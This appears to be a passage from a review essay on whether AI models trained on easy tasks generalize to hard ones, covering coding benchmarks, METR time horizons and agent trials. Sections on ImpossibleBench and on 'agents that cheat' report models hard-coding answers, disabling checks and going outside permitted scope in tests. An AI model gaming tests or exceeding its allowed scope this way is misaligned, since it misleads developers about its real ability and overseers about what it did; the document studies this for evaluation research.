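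*MetaLint* (2025) tests easy-to-hard generalization in a task closer to code review. It trains models only on easy style rules, whose violations a simple program can detect, and tests them on harder rules that people selected by hand. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, Qwen3-4B became worse at the hard rules, while a small Llama model improved slightly. Fine-tuning did teach the models the required format, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers to the easy examples encouraged transfer to the hard rules.

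### From short functions to whole projects

A model can also improve at one kind of programming without improving at another. Shibaev and colleagues tested seven publicly released models that other teams had trained to solve SWE-bench tasks. Training had raised their SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. The researchers gave the models problems from LiveCodeBench and three short tasks from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified: writing a missing function, finishing a half-written one, and repairing a broken one.

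Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons with the original models and rose in 10. Six of the seven models improved at writing a missing function, but only by 0.3 to 4.7 points. Most of the models got worse at finishing and repairing functions. Shibaev and colleagues ran each test once, so small changes may be noise. They also gave the models no tools for searching the project or running code. Learning to use those tools may be much of what models gain from SWE-bench training.

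They then trained two Qwen models on one short Django task at a time. Every model improved at the task it was trained on, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to finish functions gained 14.5 points on that task and lost 22.8 on repairing functions. Some of the losses came from models giving the wrong kind of output, such as continuing a function when they should have corrected it. The experiment didn't test these models on whole-project changes, so it doesn't show whether training on short problems prepares a model for large ones.

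Wu and colleagues found that the difficulty of the training repairs also affected transfer to other projects. Their original model solved 24.3% of 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks. Training on repairs of all difficulties raised this to 33.0%, while training on hard repairs lowered it to 22.0% and training on easy repairs lowered it to 17.0%. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) likewise reports that agents trained to fix reported problems don't reliably become better at writing tests or building libraries. It proposes training on simpler tasks that still involve exploring a project and reasoning about its code.

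### Learning to pass instead of learning to program

A pass rate counts both correct solutions and wrong ones that the tests miss. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks correctly and 20% of its wrong solutions also pass. Its pass rate is 50% + (50% × 20%), or 60%. If training raises the share of wrong solutions that pass to 40%, the pass rate rises to 70% although the model solves no more tasks. The pass rate would also reach 70% if the model learned to solve 62.5% of the tasks and 20% of its wrong solutions still passed. A developer who sees only the pass rate can't distinguish these cases.

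*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates this kind of reward hacking by giving models tasks they can't complete honestly. For example, the instructions could state the real leap-year rule while a test requires 1900 to be a leap year. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means the model exploited the tests. Frontier models in 2025 often cheated this way, and stronger models generally did so more often.

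A model that learns on easy problems to pass tests without solving the task could do the same on hard ones. Hard-coding the expected answers or turning off a check takes little more skill in a large project than in a short exercise, whereas a real solution may take much more. Reward hacking could therefore transfer further than programming skill. *ImpossibleBench* supports part of this argument by showing that capable models exploit tests, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so from easy training problems.

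### How much better tests can help

More thorough tests make this strategy less effective. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with better test cases produced larger and longer-lasting gains than training with a baseline set of tests. The difference was small on easy problems, which the model could nearly always solve already, and larger on medium and hard ones. Some of what looks like poor transfer to hard problems may therefore come from a reward that doesn't reliably distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

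In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model never saw the tests for the behaviour it had to add. Its reward was the share of those tests it passed, but on tasks that changed an existing project, the reward fell to zero if the patch broke any protected feature. On such a task, a patch that met 3 of 12 requirements without breaking anything scored 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke a protected feature scored 0.

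Scores rose on all six benchmarks tested, including from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for larger new features. The model also completed 5 of 20 tasks on SWE-Marathon, up from 1. These tasks involve building complete systems and are longer than anything in the model's training. Experts estimate that some would take a person 400 hours. The four extra tasks could be due to luck, but the improvement across the benchmarks as a whole was statistically significant.

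The model also worked differently after training. In one task, default values had to work in both named and unnamed functions. Before training, the model handled and tested only unnamed functions, so its tests couldn't detect the omission. After training, it started with the named example in the instructions and then tried other forms. Mehta and colleagues chose such cases from tasks that only the trained model had solved, so these examples illustrate the improvement but don't measure how common it was.

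This is good evidence that training on well-tested tasks can transfer to longer ones. It doesn't measure easy-to-hard generalization, because no comparison model was trained on the longer tasks. Every score also came from automatic checks, so the results don't show whether maintainers would accept more of the code. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data of this kind.

Better tests also require someone to know what the program should do. Experts wrote the checks for Mehta and colleagues' tasks, but they may not be able to do this for software that no expert fully understands. Planting bugs, as Wu and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem because the original code shows what a correct repair looks like. Researchers can therefore make a task harder by adding bugs without making it harder to grade. A request for a new feature has no original version to compare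 with, so someone still has to decide what the feature should do.

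## Trials of agents on long and open-ended tasks

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and uses the result to choose the next one. In 2026, agents could complete many self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person hours, but they did much worse when they had to choose what to investigate or judge whether a result was useful. Practice on shorter tasks can help with longer ones, but in the one close comparison, models trained on shorter tasks did much worse than models trained directly on long ones. The best-known trials of agents don't show how well training on easier tasks carries over to harder ones, because they test finished models whose developers disclose little about the training.

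### What changes when a model acts

An agent's actions change the situation it faces next, whereas an exam question stays the same whatever the model writes. Suppose an agent investigating why a company's sales forecasts have become less accurate deletes every row with a missing value early on. If most of those rows came from one region, all its later charts leave that region out, and it may report the wrong cause even though each later step was reasonable given the remaining data.

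Short tasks give a model little practice with situations that its own earlier actions created. After three actions, an agent has had few chances to create problems for itself, but after 300 it may be working mostly with files it wrote.

Acting also has an advantage over writing a proof, because the agent gets feedback as it works. If a program crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong and try again. The step-error calculation therefore overestimates the chance of failure when an agent notices and reverses its mistakes, but underestimates it when one mistake, such as choosing the wrong goal, affects everything that follows.

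If a developer can check only the final result, a run of 300 actions produces one mark, while 30 short tasks of ten actions each would produce 30. A failing mark doesn't identify the action that caused the failure, so simple reinforcement learning discourages the good actions in that run along with the bad ones.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

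According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience, on average, to attempt most of them, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Each model then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

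chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimated time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Those estimates imply a doubling time of two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been very small or much larger. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of those it had only estimates of how long they take humans.

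In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The next month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

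### How much the horizon depends on the human times

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

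The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily for longer tasks. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

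Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If these tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5, such consistent results should have been rare. Something other than length, such as whether the model knows a particular tool, must decide many of the outcomes.

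### From benchmark tasks to work inside companies

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score the result. Ordinary work depends more on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's preferences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their scores fell substantially when people judged the whole result, as in its reviews of code that had passed tests.

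OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to estimate the gap from company data. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's.

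Part of this gap may come from whose time was measured. METR's contractors start with little knowledge of a project, while a company's own employees may know it well. If a task takes a contractor two hours but an employee 20 minutes, it counts as six times shorter in the company's data, even if the agent does equally well on it. Naam's projections also convert scores on a general capability index into time horizons, which adds error. But OpenAI's own comparison shows a gap in the same direction, so the projections can't be the only cause.

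### Short tasks in training, long tasks in the test

Researchers can measure transfer from short tasks to long ones with the supervision gap recovered (SGR), by training one copy of a model on short tasks and another on long ones. Giving both copies the same number of training tasks isn't enough for a fair comparison, since 100 five-hour tasks contain 60 times as much human work as 100 five-minute tasks. Researchers could instead match the number of actions or the cost of obtaining reliable marks.

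Fithian's results suggest that a model trained on three-minute tasks could transfer well to 30-minute ones only because the longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Such transfer would be weak evidence that the model would also transfer well to tasks that take a day.

In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, practice on puzzles with one box helped with puzzles that had two, which is a small example of short-to-long transfer. Mehta and colleagues found signs of it on a much larger scale, in programming projects far longer than the training tasks. Neither experiment included a copy of the model trained on the longer tasks.

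Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison by training copies of a model to repair projects with either few or many bugs. When tested on projects with five bugs, training on few bugs produced less than a third of the gain from training on many. On projects with ten bugs, it produced no gain. Each extra bug adds work and requires the agent to continue after an earlier repair, though the number of bugs isn't the same as working time.

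A rough calculation helps explain the shortfall. A model that repairs the bug in half of single-bug projects should repair all five bugs in 0.5^5, or about 3%, of five-bug projects, if the bugs are equally hard and independent of each other. The table applies this calculation to the 22 test projects.

| Training | Projects with 1 bug repaired | Projects with 5 bugs, expected repairs | Projects with 5 bugs, actual repairs |
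|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 11 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hard tasks | 5 | 0.01 | 4 |
| All difficulties | 16 | 4.5 | 5 |

The copy trained on easy tasks failed about as often as we would expect from accumulating errors alone, so its failure needs no further explanation, such as confusion in longer tasks. More surprisingly, the copy trained on hard tasks repaired far more five-bug projects than we would expect from its single-bug score. It may have learned to keep searching after the first repair. It may also have treated every project as having many bugs and damaged working code when there was only one, in which case its single-bug score understates its skill.

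If accumulating errors are the main problem, a developer could keep training on short tasks until the model almost never fails them. A model that repaired 95% of single bugs should repair all five bugs in 77% of projects. If long tasks also require habits that short ones never call for, such as checking for further faults, the developer would need at least some long tasks in training. Wu and colleagues had only 22 test projects, too few to show which problem matters more.

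### Research questions from unpublished papers

Research is harder to specify than repair work, because a researcher has to decide what to try and recognise when an idea has failed. Shadow evaluations test these skills with questions from unpublished research, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

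The agents ran the experiments and completed all of the engineering without human help, but the authors, who are experts on the same question, rejected both results.

Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary benchmarks test narrow tasks with verifiable answers, and peer review is overstretched and inconsistent. The original authors understand the question unusually well and know what their research on it found, but they may prefer an approach like their own. With only two projects, two failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 84%. As with METR's small review of code, the experts' reasons for rejecting the work are more informative than the success rate.

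*EXP-Bench* tests agents on 461 research tasks from 51 papers. Leading agents of 2025 scored 20% to 35% on aspects such as experimental design and implementation, but completed only 0.5% of whole experiments. An agent with a 27% chance of success on each of four independent parts would complete all four at about the same rate. The agents tested are now out of date, but a high score on the separate parts of a research task can still overstate how often an agent completes all of it.

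### Judging what is worth doing

METR's November update includes a more direct test of judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged whether the designs were useful. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Apparently, a design can narrowly meet METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would use.

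In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task tests models as evaluators, so it bears on whether developers could use them to grade open-ended work. A weak evaluator would be a poor source of rewards even if the model being trained were a capable writer.

On a more open-ended research task, METR also saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In difficult software tasks, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR concluded in June that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

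Progress on these tasks is hard to track because the scores depend on a few experts' opinions. Matt Putz, a researcher on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI has sped up AI development despite having weak research judgment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

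The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the growth rate increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

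METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This estimate is compatible with the poor results on open-ended research, because agents can help without choosing the research questions. If engineering takes 60% of a research team's time and agents make it five times as fast, the team needs 52% of the original time (40% + 12%). It then works 1.9 times as fast, although people still make every judgment about what to study. Even instant engineering would make this team only 2.5 times as fast, unless agents also took over some of the judgment. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building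 AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The capability index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar speed-up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

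### Finished models with unknown training

None of these trials varied how the agents were trained, so they don't establish whether agents do badly at research because developers trained them on tasks with checkable answers. The explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, and it is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to appear.

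One developer might have trained its model only on short programming tasks, while another also used long research projects graded by experts. Both models could produce research that experts reject. The first might have failed because its skills didn't transfer, and the second because the grades were unreliable or too few. Either model could also fail because its tools were unsuitable or it ran out of computing time.

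A successful trial would be just as hard to interpret because the agent might have learned the skill from easy tasks or from expert-graded work on similar questions. The recent proofs of open problems are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Agents that cheat

Cheating can make an agent look more capable than it is. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses a language model to review each run's reasoning and actions. Because this monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the amount of cheating it detects as a minimum.

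Undetected cheating can inflate a time horizon, because exploiting a weak check may be no harder on a long task than on a short one. Suppose the model in the earlier example, whose true horizon is 12 hours, cheats successfully on 20% of the attempts it would otherwise fail. It would appear to succeed half the time on 20-hour tasks, where its honest success rate is 37.5%. METR searches for such runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review the flagged runs before it finalises the scores.
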